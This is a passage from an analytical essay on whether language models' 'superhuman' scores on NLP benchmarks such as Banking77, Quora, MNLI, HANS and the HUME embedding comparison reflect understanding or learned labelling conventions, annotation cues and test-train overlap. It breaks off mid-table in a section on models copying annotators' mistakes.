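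None of the 41 models reached 80% on Banking77. Larger models may do better. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 80.3% over five datasets that included Banking77 and CLINC150. They argue that uncertainty in this kind of task comes mostly from ambiguity, not missing knowledge, but they assume this more than they test it. In *RuleChef* (2026), a much larger model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, got over 98% on 200 Banking77 queries without fine-tuning, but the queries came from only 25 of the 77 categories. Those 25 may have included few similar categories, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on all 77.

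This is indirect evidence about people, who have weaknesses that models don't. But if small models lose points on Banking77 when they have no examples and regain them with training, at least part of the difficulty comes from the categories rather than from human memory.

### Labels that are wrong

The gold labels could also be at fault. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automatic methods to look for mistakes in the training set. One flagged queries whose label was unlikely according to a model, and the other flagged pairs of nearly identical queries with different labels. Together they flagged 1,428 of the 10,003 queries, or 14%. Some look like slips, such as "how many days processing new card?" being filed under contactless payments that don't work. Others come from overlapping categories. For example, two queries that both ask how long a new card will take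 are labeled "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate".

The true share of errors is probably well below 14%, because Ying and Thomas hadn't yet checked the flagged queries by hand. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check labels that a similar method had flagged in ten other datasets, and 51% were wrong. At that rate, about 7% of Banking77's training labels would be wrong. When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged queries from both the training and test data, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, but removing doubtful questions makes a test easier for almost anyone.

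The scores of fine-tuned models set a rough limit on how much random labelling mistakes can lower a score. When a labeller picks the wrong category by accident, nothing in the query or the training set predicts that label, so a model can match it only by luck. Since the best models match 94.9% of the test labels, random mistakes can hardly affect much more than 5% of them. The best score in 2026 is only 1.3 points above BERT's from 2020, which suggests that little is left to learn. Random mistakes lower people's scores by the same few points as models' scores, so they can't explain a gap of 25 points or more.

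With enough examples, however, a model can learn oddities that are consistent. Suppose the labellers put every question about delivery times under "card_arrival" if the customer mentioned having already ordered the card. A model with 130 examples of each category could learn this rule, while a worker with 50 examples in all would probably see at most one such question.

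## What do models learn from thousands of labelled examples?

Labelled examples can teach a model the skill a task is supposed to test, the dataset's labelling convention, or accidental cues. An accidental cue is a feature that tends to occur with a label but doesn't justify it, such as a word the item writers overused. Learning any of these raises a model's score on a test from the same source, but only the skill is what people normally mean by understanding.

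A right answer often doesn't show whether the model understood the text or used a pattern in the dataset. In one CommitmentBank item, a speaker says "she doesn't know that this is a cat yet", and the test-taker judges the statement "this is a cat". The gold label is "true". A reader gets this right because people normally say "doesn't know that" only about things they believe. But Declerck and colleagues found that the label in this dataset is usually "true" when the statement appears word for word in the text, and "false" when it follows a phrase like "I don't think". A model could learn this simpler pattern and answer the cat item correctly without understanding the verb "know".

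### Learning the task itself

BERT learned much of its skill at inference from labelled examples. People did about equally well on the two inference tasks, MNLI and RTE (92.0 and 93.6), but BERT scored 86.7 on MNLI and 70.1 on RTE, which has far fewer training examples. Training BERT on MNLI first raised its RTE score by about seven points. A convention peculiar to MNLI wouldn't have helped on RTE, though a cue that both datasets share might have.

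Newer models need far fewer examples to learn this skill. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six pre-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on five inference benchmarks. On four of the five, the models did poorly with no examples and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B only an instruction, and it scored 89.3% on MNLI, higher than BERT after training on the full set of hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. OLMo's pre-training data may have included some labelled inference problems.

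However, BERT never beat people on MNLI or RTE. The examples that taught it to draw inferences only brought it closer to the human scores. Its leads on Quora and MRPC need further explanation.

### When are two questions the same?

On Quora, the most likely explanation is the labelling convention, which Nangia and Bowman could not put into short instructions. The pairs they print show why. Asking how you know you're in love counts as the same question as asking how to tell love from attraction. Asking for the easiest and cheapest way to lose weight fast counts as the same as asking for the easiest and fastest ways, although the second question doesn't mention price. But asking how long a 10,000 mAh power bank takes to charge counts as different from asking the same about a 13,000 mAh one.

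The rule may be that two questions are the same if one page of answers would serve for both. That fits these three pairs, but it fits less well with the two questions about free education for Indian students, which the dataset treats as different. Even a worker who guessed the rule correctly would have to decide how much the answers must overlap. Very few such cases appear among the worker's 20 examples, while BERT had seen thousands of them with labels.

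Convention doesn't have to settle many items for a weaker reader to come out ahead. Suppose that 75% of the items have a clear answer, and that convention decides between two labels on the other 25%:

| | Clear items | Convention items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 97% | 50%, by guessing | 0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 50 ≈ 85% |
| Model | 93% | 85% | 0.75 × 93 + 0.25 × 85 = 91% |

The model wins by six points although it reads less well. It doesn't even need to know the convention well, since 62% on the convention items would be enough to draw level with the reader. Nor does the dataset need so many of them. The reader is 4 points better on clear items and the model is 35 points better on convention items, so if c is the share of convention items, the model leads whenever

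35c > 4(1 − c)

This holds once c is above 4/39, or about 10%.

### Items on which all five people agreed

The obvious remedy is to score clear items and convention items separately, but datasets don't mark which is which. Nangia and Bowman used agreement as a rough guide. They rescored people and BERT on only those test items where all five workers had chosen the same label:

| Task | People, all items | BERT, all items | BERT's lead | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items | BERT's lead |
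|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, accuracy | 80.4 | 89.3 | 8.9 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 3.1 |
| Quora, F1 | 59.5 | 72.1 | 12.6 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 3.9 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 80.8 | 85.4 | 4.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | −1.3 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 91.2 | 92.7 | 1.5 | 95.1 | 93.6 | −1.5 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 92.0 | 86.7 | −5.3 | 98.5 | 96.4 | −2.1 |

With only unanimous items kept, BERT's lead over people shrank by about two thirds on Quora and reversed on MRPC and QNLI. Nangia and Bowman reason that this selection removes items on which the instructions gave no clear advice and items that are hard even for someone who understands the task. BERT learned from a large training set and not from the instructions, so only the hard items should have lowered its score. On Quora, BERT gained 3.2 points and people 9.0, which Nangia and Bowman take as support for their view that vague guidelines had lowered people's scores.

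This test favours people, though, because their own answers decide which items count. In the earlier example, five workers each get 80% of two-way items right and make independent mistakes, so their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. All five are right on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the items, and all five are wrong on 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so they score 99.9% on unanimous items. They gain six points only because the selection removed the items on which they disagreed. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs would gain nothing. If researchers instead chose the items on which five separately trained copies of BERT agreed, the same effect would raise BERT's score.

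A fairer version would use one group of workers to choose the items and another to set the human score. Agreement by chance would then no longer raise the human score, although the chosen items would still be ones that people tend to find easy. The samples are also small. With 500 items per task, a 1.3-point reversal on MRPC is at most six or seven items.

The unanimous mistakes are better evidence that conventions matter. When all five workers agreed, their answer contradicted the gold label on 10.6% of Quora items and 9.8% of MRPC items, compared with 1.5% on MNLI and none on the sentiment task. Independent slips would almost never produce this many unanimous errors, so either the labels are wrong or they follow a rule that the workers consistently misjudged. BERT missed only 7.5% of the same Quora items, so on at least 3.1% of them it matched a label that all five workers had rejected.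 This would happen if BERT had learned Quora's convention, or a cue correlated with it, and it is hard to explain by better reading.

Declerck and colleagues draw a further conclusion from the same results. They note that on some tasks, systems score lower on the unanimous items than on the full test, and they suspect that the systems had learned quirks of the dataset. The evidence for this is thin. BERT's accuracy fell only on WNLI, from 65.1 to 59.3, and no system on the leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving WNLI's most common label. A system that does no better than that will lose points whenever the label happens to be rarer among the selected items. (One of the two correlations used for STS-B also fell, but the other rose by eight points.)

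### Answering with half the problem

Researchers have documented accidental cues best in natural language inference, the task in MNLI and RTE. Each item has a premise, which the test-taker accepts as true, and a hypothesis, which may follow from it, contradict it or do neither. To build MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Crowd workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses in predictable ways. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote that there were at least three people there (which follows), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (which may or may not be true), and that she was not taking money for any of them (a contradiction). Across the dataset, vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest that a hypothesis follows, an added purpose suggests that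 it is neutral, and words such as "nobody" suggest a contradiction. The workers' guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits, since the sample answers described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and added a purpose by saying that some puppies were running to catch a stick.

If hypotheses contain such cues, a program should be able to guess labels without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% and 55.5% with a neural network, and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one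 of the six, their model scored 86.6%, while the best published system that saw the whole problem scored 80.6%.

These figures show that a model could score well from cues, but not that full models do. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the tests into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. It evidently relied on the cues to some extent, but it still did much better than chance on the hard items, so it had also learned something about how the two sentences relate.

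It can be hard to separate a cue from the skill. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a more general word than "dog", and that a model needs to know this to draw inferences. Deleting all the easy items would also remove examples that teach such knowledge.

People who practise on 20 items are unlikely to notice that "nobody" goes with one label, so cues like this give a trained model an advantage over them. But BERT still did not outscore people on MNLI, even with cues this strong.

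### When shared words mislead

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for a cue that involves both sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, which a model could treat as a separate cue. But the rule fails on a pair like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

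A test called HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, of which half fit the rule and half break it. In some pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In others, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "the actor danced" appears inside "The doctor near the actor danced". The stretch can also be a complete clause, such as "the artist slept" after "if".

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the pairs right where the rule works and 4% to 16% where the rule fails. It got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. Random guessing would have got half right.

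People did far better. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate where the rule works (75%) and where it fails (77%), so they weren't following it. (The 95 workers behind these figures were the ones who made no mistakes on ten simple control items. McCoy and colleagues discarded the other 105.)

They then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, and its score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. BERT had been able to learn the difference between "the doctors visited the lawyer" and its reverse, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to. But it learned unevenly from the new examples. When they left the swapped sentences out of the extra training data, BERT still got all of those right. When they left out passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", from which it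 follows that the tourists supported the authors, BERT got none right. It had probably learned another cue from the other examples, that a passive premise means "doesn't follow".

A model's MNLI score hardly shows whether it relies on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding such shortcuts and training BERT to depend on them less. The method raised accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, though results varied widely between training runs. MNLI accuracy fell by less than a point, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the model that relied more on shared words.

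### Test questions that repeat training questions

The strongest possible cue is a training question with the same meaning as the test question. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked for these by hand, using 1,000 test questions from each of three popular sets of factual questions. Between 28% and 34% had a near-duplicate in the published training set, often differing by only a word or two. For example, the test question "Who plays Max's voice in A Goofy Movie" matched a training question about who does the voice. Across the full tests, between 58% and 72% of the answers also appeared as answers in the training set.

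On one of the datasets, Natural Questions, scores depended heavily on this overlap:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which consults Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, answering from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, answering from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
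| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART almost never answered a question correctly unless it had seen the answer in training. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training question did slightly better overall, even though it can't produce a new answer.

Memory explains only part of the drop from left to right. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and famous people, to be rarer among the new answers, so the questions in the last column are probably harder as well as unfamiliar. Fusion-in-Decoder still got about a third of them right, which it couldn't have done by recalling training answers.

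Lewis and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't invalidate any superhuman score. But they show how much a large training set can help on a randomly divided dataset. For example, a person who had never seen the training questions would have to know already who voiced Max.

### Newer models and old cues

The experiments above on cues and repeated questions all used models from 2020 or earlier. Newer models do much better on HANS, though shared words still mislead some of them:

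| | MNLI | HANS, all pairs | HANS, pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI (2019) | 84 | 55 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 91.7 | 70.6 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only (2024) | 91 | 82 | – |
| Crowd workers | 92 | 76 | 77 |
| Linguists | – | 97 | – |

The Llama figures come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026). The small Llama model nearly matched the crowd workers on MNLI but scored below chance on the pairs that break the rule. The GPT-4o figures come from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* by Min, Yang and Wein (2025), who also retrained BERT and again got only 52% on HANS. GPT-4o beat the crowd workers by six points without any HANS examples, but the workers' 76% is an average of individual answers. A majority vote, like the one used for their 92 on MNLI, might well have closed the gap.

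Talman and Chatzikyriakidis went further in November 2026 with eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed all the nouns from inference problems, which leaves a person with little to go on, and measured how much of each model's performance survived. If s is the accuracy on the intact items, s′ the accuracy without nouns and c the accuracy from guessing, the share that survives is

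R = 100 × (s′ − c) / (s − c)

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on the intact items and kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy (R = 72) when the nouns were removed. Chance accuracy (c) is 33.3% with three labels, so the model still got about 72.5% of the items right without nouns.

Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, which left fewer cues in their sentences. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

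To rule out memorisation of the test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new problems from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on new problems in MNLI's style than on problems written to avoid its cues. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry the cues, the difference reversed.

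Recent models can also use these cues without being fine-tuned on MNLI, which suggests that the thousands of labelled examples are not the only reason models use them. Some of the cues may be close to common sense, since a person who saw only "Nobody is outside" might also guess that it contradicts something. The experiment also doesn't show how much the models rely on cues when the nouns are present. A model that can guess the answer without the nouns may still read the full text properly.

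The cues remain even when a model writes the test items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a version of BERT trained only on SNLI's hypotheses got 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had apparently used the same cues as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

### When the convention is the job

A defender of the superhuman scores can accept all this about conventions and reply that learning one is a real and useful skill. Much paid work consists of applying somebody's convention. A question site needs duplicates merged by its own rule, and a bank needs each query to reach the team that handles it, even if an outsider would label it differently. A new employee may take weeks to learn such rules. If BERT learned Quora's rule from examples when two researchers couldn't write it down, that is an achievement,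 and a company could reasonably prefer BERT to a worker who has seen 20 examples.

This is a good reply if the claim is about doing that job, but then the people in the comparison should know the job too. BERT's score of 89.3 shows that it applied Quora's convention better than newcomers did, not whether it would beat a moderator who had worked with the rule for a year. The reply also doesn't support the broader claim that the model understands English better, because someone can learn where Quora draws its line without getting better at reading.

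Dataset makers could help by saying what they want from their labellers. Declerck and colleagues recommend using Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one view set out in guidelines, and descriptive labelling, which records the labellers' own views. The makers of a prescriptive dataset can give the guidelines to the people who set the human baseline, who then don't have to work out the rule from examples.

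Accidental cues are harder to defend in this way than conventions, which stay useful as long as the employer keeps them. A cue helps only with items from the same source. Crowd workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses for the dataset, and there is no practical need for a machine to classify more of them.

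## What does a higher score mean when people disagree about the answers?

When people disagree about the answers, a model's higher score is weaker evidence that it understands more. People may disagree because the gold labels are arbitrary, the task is new to them, or a text has more than one reasonable answer. In HUME, a 2025 comparison of people with embedding models, the models outscored people by the most on the tasks where annotators agreed least, and El Assadi and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing quirks of the labels. That explanation is probably right for their emotion task, but it looks wrong for another task on which people agreed even less.

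### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people mark 100 messages as angry or not angry. They both call 20 messages angry and 60 not angry, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80% of the messages, but some of that is luck. Each of them called 30 messages angry, so if they had handed out labels at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

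κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fleiss' kappa, which HUME uses, pools everyone's labels to work out the chance level, so it also works for more than two people. (Here it gives the same result, because both people used "angry" equally often.) By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". The calculation doesn't use gold labels, so two people who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

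### HUME's results

An embedding model only turns texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and can't label anything by itself. To sort tweets by emotion, researchers embed some labelled tweets, train a simple classifier on the embeddings, and use it to label new tweets. For other tasks, a program groups texts whose embeddings are close together, or ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to a query's.

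El Assadi and colleagues selected 16 datasets from MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models that had no human baseline. (Its expanded version, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.) Some datasets came in several languages, so there were 26 tasks in total, in English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian. Thirteen models, with between 23 million and 7 billion parameters, answered the same 20 to 50 items per task as the human participants.

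The annotators were three of the researchers, all men between 20 and 35 with experience in language technology. Two annotated each English task, and one annotated each task in another language. They had written instructions but no training for the particular tasks, and they never saw a gold label. Many of the datasets had no published guidelines, so the team based its instructions on the descriptions in the original papers.

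People averaged 77.6 and came fourth, behind Jasper (80.1), SFR-Embedding-Mistral (78.3) and E5-Mistral (78.2). They beat all 13 models on four of the ten tasks in other languages, including Arabic sentiment, where they scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. On each of the 16 English tasks, at least one model beat them:

| English task | Type | Items | Agreement between annotators | People | Best model | Model's lead |
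|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | clustering | 30 | 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 |
| SIB200 (sentences by topic) | clustering | 30 | 0.15 | 54.0 | 83.3 | 29.3 |
| Multilingual Sentiment | classification | 40 | 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 | 18.0 |
| Emotion | classification | 48 | 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 | 29.6 |
| Tweet Sentiment | classification | 45 | 0.41 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 6.5 |
| Reddit | clustering | 30 | 0.42 | 68.8 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
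| Toxic Conversations | classification | 45 | 0.55 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.4 |
| STSBenchmark | similarity | 50 | 0.58 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 10.5 |
| SICK-R | similarity | 40 | 0.63 | 82.7 | 94.1 | 11.4 |
| Wikipedia | reranking | 30 | 0.64 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 8.2 |
| Robust04 | reranking | 49 | 0.75 | 88.5 | 98.8 | 10.3 |
| STS22 | similarity | 30 | 0.75 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 4.5 |
| STS12 | similarity | 50 | 0.77 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 0.8 |
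| Core17 | reranking | 20 | 0.80 | 85.2 | 98.8 | 13.6 |
| News21 | reranking | 31 | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 7.3 |
| WikiCities | clustering | 30 | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 2.4 |

(Agreement is kappa for classification, a similar chance-corrected index for clustering, and a correlation for the rest.)

The "best model" column overstates how well the models did, because it takes the highest of 13 scores on a few dozen items. People outscored the median model on 16 of the 26 tasks.

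El Assadi and colleagues report that the best model's score fell outside the human 95% confidence interval on 14 tasks, with the model ahead on 12. Seven of those 12 are clustering or reranking tasks, for which the interval is just the range between the two annotators' scores. A third annotator of similar ability would score outside that range two times in three, so these seven leads are less certain than they look.

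Jasper's overall lead of 2.5 points comes almost entirely from two tasks. It beat people by 29.6 points on emotion and 34.7 on arXiv clustering, which together add 2.5 points to its average lead over 26 tasks. On the other 24 tasks, Jasper and the people were practically level on average. Leaving out the two Arabic tasks where Jasper did worst against people would instead double its lead.

### Guessing a stranger's hashtag

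The emotion task asks which of six emotions a tweet expresses. The two annotators agreed on 52.1% of the tweets, and the human score was 45.8%. (In their text, El Assadi and colleagues give 87.1% for the best model, but that is Jasper's average over the four English classification tasks. On this one it scored 75.4%.)

The gold labels came from hashtags, not from readers' judgments. In *CARER*, Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected tweets using 339 hashtags, each assigned to one of eight emotions, and labeled each tweet with the emotion of its last hashtag. A tweet ending in #depressed was labeled sadness, and one ending in #strange was labeled surprise. They then hid the hashtags from the classifier. HUME uses a version of this data with six emotions.

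HUME's annotators were therefore trying to guess how a stranger had tagged a tweet. Some of the answers are baffling. The gold label for "i feel shame in a strange way" is surprise. The label is joy for a tweet that begins "i feel very cheated since i am supporting the family" and goes on to complain about someone who plays games for hours a day.

Labels of this kind can be a long way from what readers see. In a study of another set of tweets labelled by their last hashtag, Štajner (2021), in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*, had six trained and paid annotators label 210 tweets. Any two of them agreed on 50.4% of the tweets on average (κ = 0.41), but an annotator matched the hashtag on only 28.2% (κ = 0.17). On 42.4% of the tweets, not one of the six chose the hashtag's emotion. All six labelled a tweet about dirty underwear on the floor of a men's room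 as disgust, but its gold label was fear. In another case, someone had evidently used #fear as a word in a sentence about courage, and removing the hashtag left a gap in the sentence. (The annotators could also answer "neutral", which no hashtag label ever was, so the 28.2% is a little harsh on them.)

HUME's annotators did better than that. They matched the hashtag on 45.8% of tweets and each other on 52.1%. With 48 tweets, that difference could easily be chance, so the annotators agreed with the hashtags about as often as they agreed with each other. Jasper matched the hashtag on three quarters of the tweets, which suggests that it had learned habits the two annotators didn't share. It might also identify emotions better than they do, since the hashtag came from the tweet's writer, who presumably knew how they felt, but the tweet about feeling cheated makes that harder to believe.

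### Where the models' advantage came from

The classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the emotion task, while the people had none. El Assadi and colleagues don't say how many examples there were, but MTEB normally uses between 8 and 32 per category. For six emotions that would be roughly 50 to 200 tweets, which a person could read in an hour.

These examples alone can't explain the lead. Every model's classifier was trained in the same way, yet seven of the 13 models scored below the people. The multilingual E5 models got between 33.8 and 38.5, SFR-Embedding-Mistral got 46.7, and only Jasper (75.4) and its close relative Stella (71.9) got above 57. The difference that set those two apart was already in the embeddings before the classifier was trained on any labelled tweets.

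Jasper and Stella learned by distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a stronger teacher. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) explains that this training brings the student's embeddings as close as possible to those of its teachers. According to *Jasper and Stella* (2024), Jasper's text came mostly from a large collection of educational web pages and didn't need emotion labels. But if a teacher had trained on labelled emotion tweets, its embeddings would separate joyful tweets from fearful ones. A student could copy that separation without seeing a label, which would expose it indirectly to the teacher's training data.

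The scores fit this idea. On the four English classification tasks, Jasper and Stella averaged 87.1 and 84.0, while no other model got above 76.5. But on English reranking, clustering and similarity, at least one other model did better than both. If they understood English better in general, we would expect them to lead on those tasks too. Their training method may still suit classification in particular. El Assadi and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose what a model was trained on, which makes such explanations hard to check.

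In the arXiv task, people and models had to sort 30 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, into groups without any labelled examples. The gold labels were the site's own subject categories. The two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. That isn't very surprising, since a paper on learning from sound and video together could reasonably go with computer vision, audio processing or machine learning. Someone who sorts by method and someone who sorts by application may produce sensible but very different groupings. The people also chose their own groups, while MTEB's usual procedure gives the clustering program the number of groups to make.

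### Does disagreement make a lead suspect?

El Assadi and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.82 between annotators' agreement and the models' lead in a slide for the conference where they presented HUME. The 16 English tasks in the table above give the same figure. The correlation weakens to −0.59 without the four clustering tasks, and calculating it involves treating three different measures of agreement as one scale.

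Part of this correlation is simple arithmetic. When two annotators disagree about an item, at most one of them can match the gold label. If they agree on a share p of the items, their average accuracy can't be higher than

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

On the emotion task, these two people could not have averaged more than (1 + 0.521)/2, or 76%, even with flawless gold labels, so a good model would have beaten them easily. Low agreement lowers the human score whether the problem is with the labels or with the people.

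(One of HUME's own figures breaks this limit. On Tweet Sentiment, the annotators agreed on 62.2% of items, so they can't have averaged more than 81.1%, yet the human score is 84.4%. El Assadi and colleagues may have scored a single label per item instead of averaging the two annotators, but they don't explain how they would have chosen it.)

The English part of Multilingual Sentiment is a good test of El Assadi and colleagues' conclusion, because its kappa of 0.24 is even lower than the emotion task's 0.39. Models could not predict arbitrary labels without training on them. But nine chat models given only the annotators' instructions matched between 93% and 100% of the sentiment labels, while all nine scored below the annotators on emotion. The sentiment labels therefore seem mostly sound, and the annotators probably misjudged the task or labelled it carelessly. On emotion, the labels look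 like a larger problem than the annotators' mistakes.

The annotators' lack of training could produce this kind of disagreement. Two people who have never picked mushrooms may disagree about which ones are edible, even though the question has a correct answer. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that experts would probably have done better, particularly on technical tasks.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. El Assadi and colleagues recommend reranking tasks as reliable targets because annotators agreed on them. But people could only mark each document as relevant or irrelevant, while the models gave every document a score, and the measure is higher when relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones. A person who wrongly marked a document as relevant couldn't rank it below the others they had marked relevant. On Core17, the smallest model in the study scored 95.6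 and people scored 85.2, a gap that probably reflects this format more than the model's grasp of the news.

HUME's data could support a better test. The two annotators agreed on 25 of the 48 emotion tweets. If Jasper's errors on those 25 were mostly cases where both annotators matched the hashtag, its lead would come from tweets that readers find ambiguous. If Jasper often matched the hashtag where both annotators agreed on a different emotion, it would have learned something about the labels that readers don't see in the text. The result would be rough with so few tweets, but two people could label 500 more in only a few hours.

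### Can a model beat the people who label the data?

On many benchmarks, the gold labels are majority votes of human annotators, and a model can't score above 100% agreement with those labels. Some researchers have concluded that the agreement between annotators limits how good a model can be. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) set out to show that a model can still be more accurate than the average annotator, and that researchers can sometimes prove it without knowing the true answers.

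In the version of the paper published in 2023, Xu and colleagues cite work by Lewis Goldberg from 1970, in which a simple formula fitted to experts' judgments predicted outcomes better than the experts themselves. An expert's judgment varies with mood and attention, and a formula keeps only the consistent part. A model trained on thousands of human labels may likewise average out the annotators' slips.

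The proof assumes every item has a true label that nobody can see. It uses an upper limit on how often people are right and a lower limit on how often the model is right. If the model's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the model is right more often than people.

For the people, Xu and colleagues assume that annotators tend to be right on the same items, because some items are easier than others. Suppose annotators i and j are right on shares a_i and a_j of the items. Whenever both are right, they agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right, which by the assumption is at least a_i × a_j. Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives

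average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

If any two of three annotators agree on 81% of items, their average accuracy is at most about √0.81, or 90%. To be strictly valid, the average has to include each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit to 93%. Xu and colleagues calculate both versions. The lower one is only an approximation, but it improves as the number of annotators grows. (The strict limit holds even without the assumption. On any item, the square of the share of annotators who are right is no more than the share of pairs that agree, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.)

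The assumption about the model is that when the majority of annotators is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat their mistake. When the majority is right, the model is correct exactly when it agrees with the majority. So, under this assumption, the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority, which is the ordinary benchmark score.

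Xu and colleagues applied this to two datasets of English text. SST contains film reviews, labelled with either two or five grades of sentiment, and SNLI is the inference dataset whose hypotheses contain so many cues:

| | SST, five grades | SST, two grades | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,210 | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| Annotators per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Most the average person can score, strict | 79.0 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
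| Most the average person can score, approximate | 66.0 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| An early pre-trained model | 55.5 (BERT) | 94.9 (BERT) | 89.9 (the first GPT) |
| Best model | 59.1 | 97.1 | 91.9 |

The best models passed even the strict limit on SNLI and on two-grade sentiment. None came close to the limits on five-grade sentiment, where people disagree much more and the limits are therefore looser.

Sampling error weakens these results. For N test items, Xu and colleagues calculate a confidence that the model really is ahead:

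confidence = 1 − exp(−2N t_u²) − exp(−2N t_l²)

Here, t_u and t_l are safety margins for the people's limit U and the model's score L, chosen so that L − t_l = √(U² + t_u). A bigger test or a wider gap between L and U allows more confidence. Using the approximate limit, the paper reports confidence of at least 0.9999 for the best SNLI model but only 0.62 for the best two-grade sentiment model. BERT's result is below zero, so it gives no assurance. With the strict limit, the same formula gives about 0.7 for the best SNLI model.

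On HUME's emotion task, the approximate limit for the two annotators would be √0.521, or 72%. Jasper's score of 75.4 is above that, but 48 tweets are far too few to be confident in the difference.

### Models that copy people's mistakes

The assumption about the model is the weak point. Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But random guessing is a poor guide to a model trained on thousands of labels from the same kind of annotators, because such a model could have learned their shared mistakes.

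In an invented example, a task has two labels, and a common misreading leads people to the wrong one on 20% of the items. A large group of annotators each gives the group's usual answer 90% of the time, right or wrong. A model trained on their labels gives the usual answer on 90% of the ordinary items and on all of the misread ones:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
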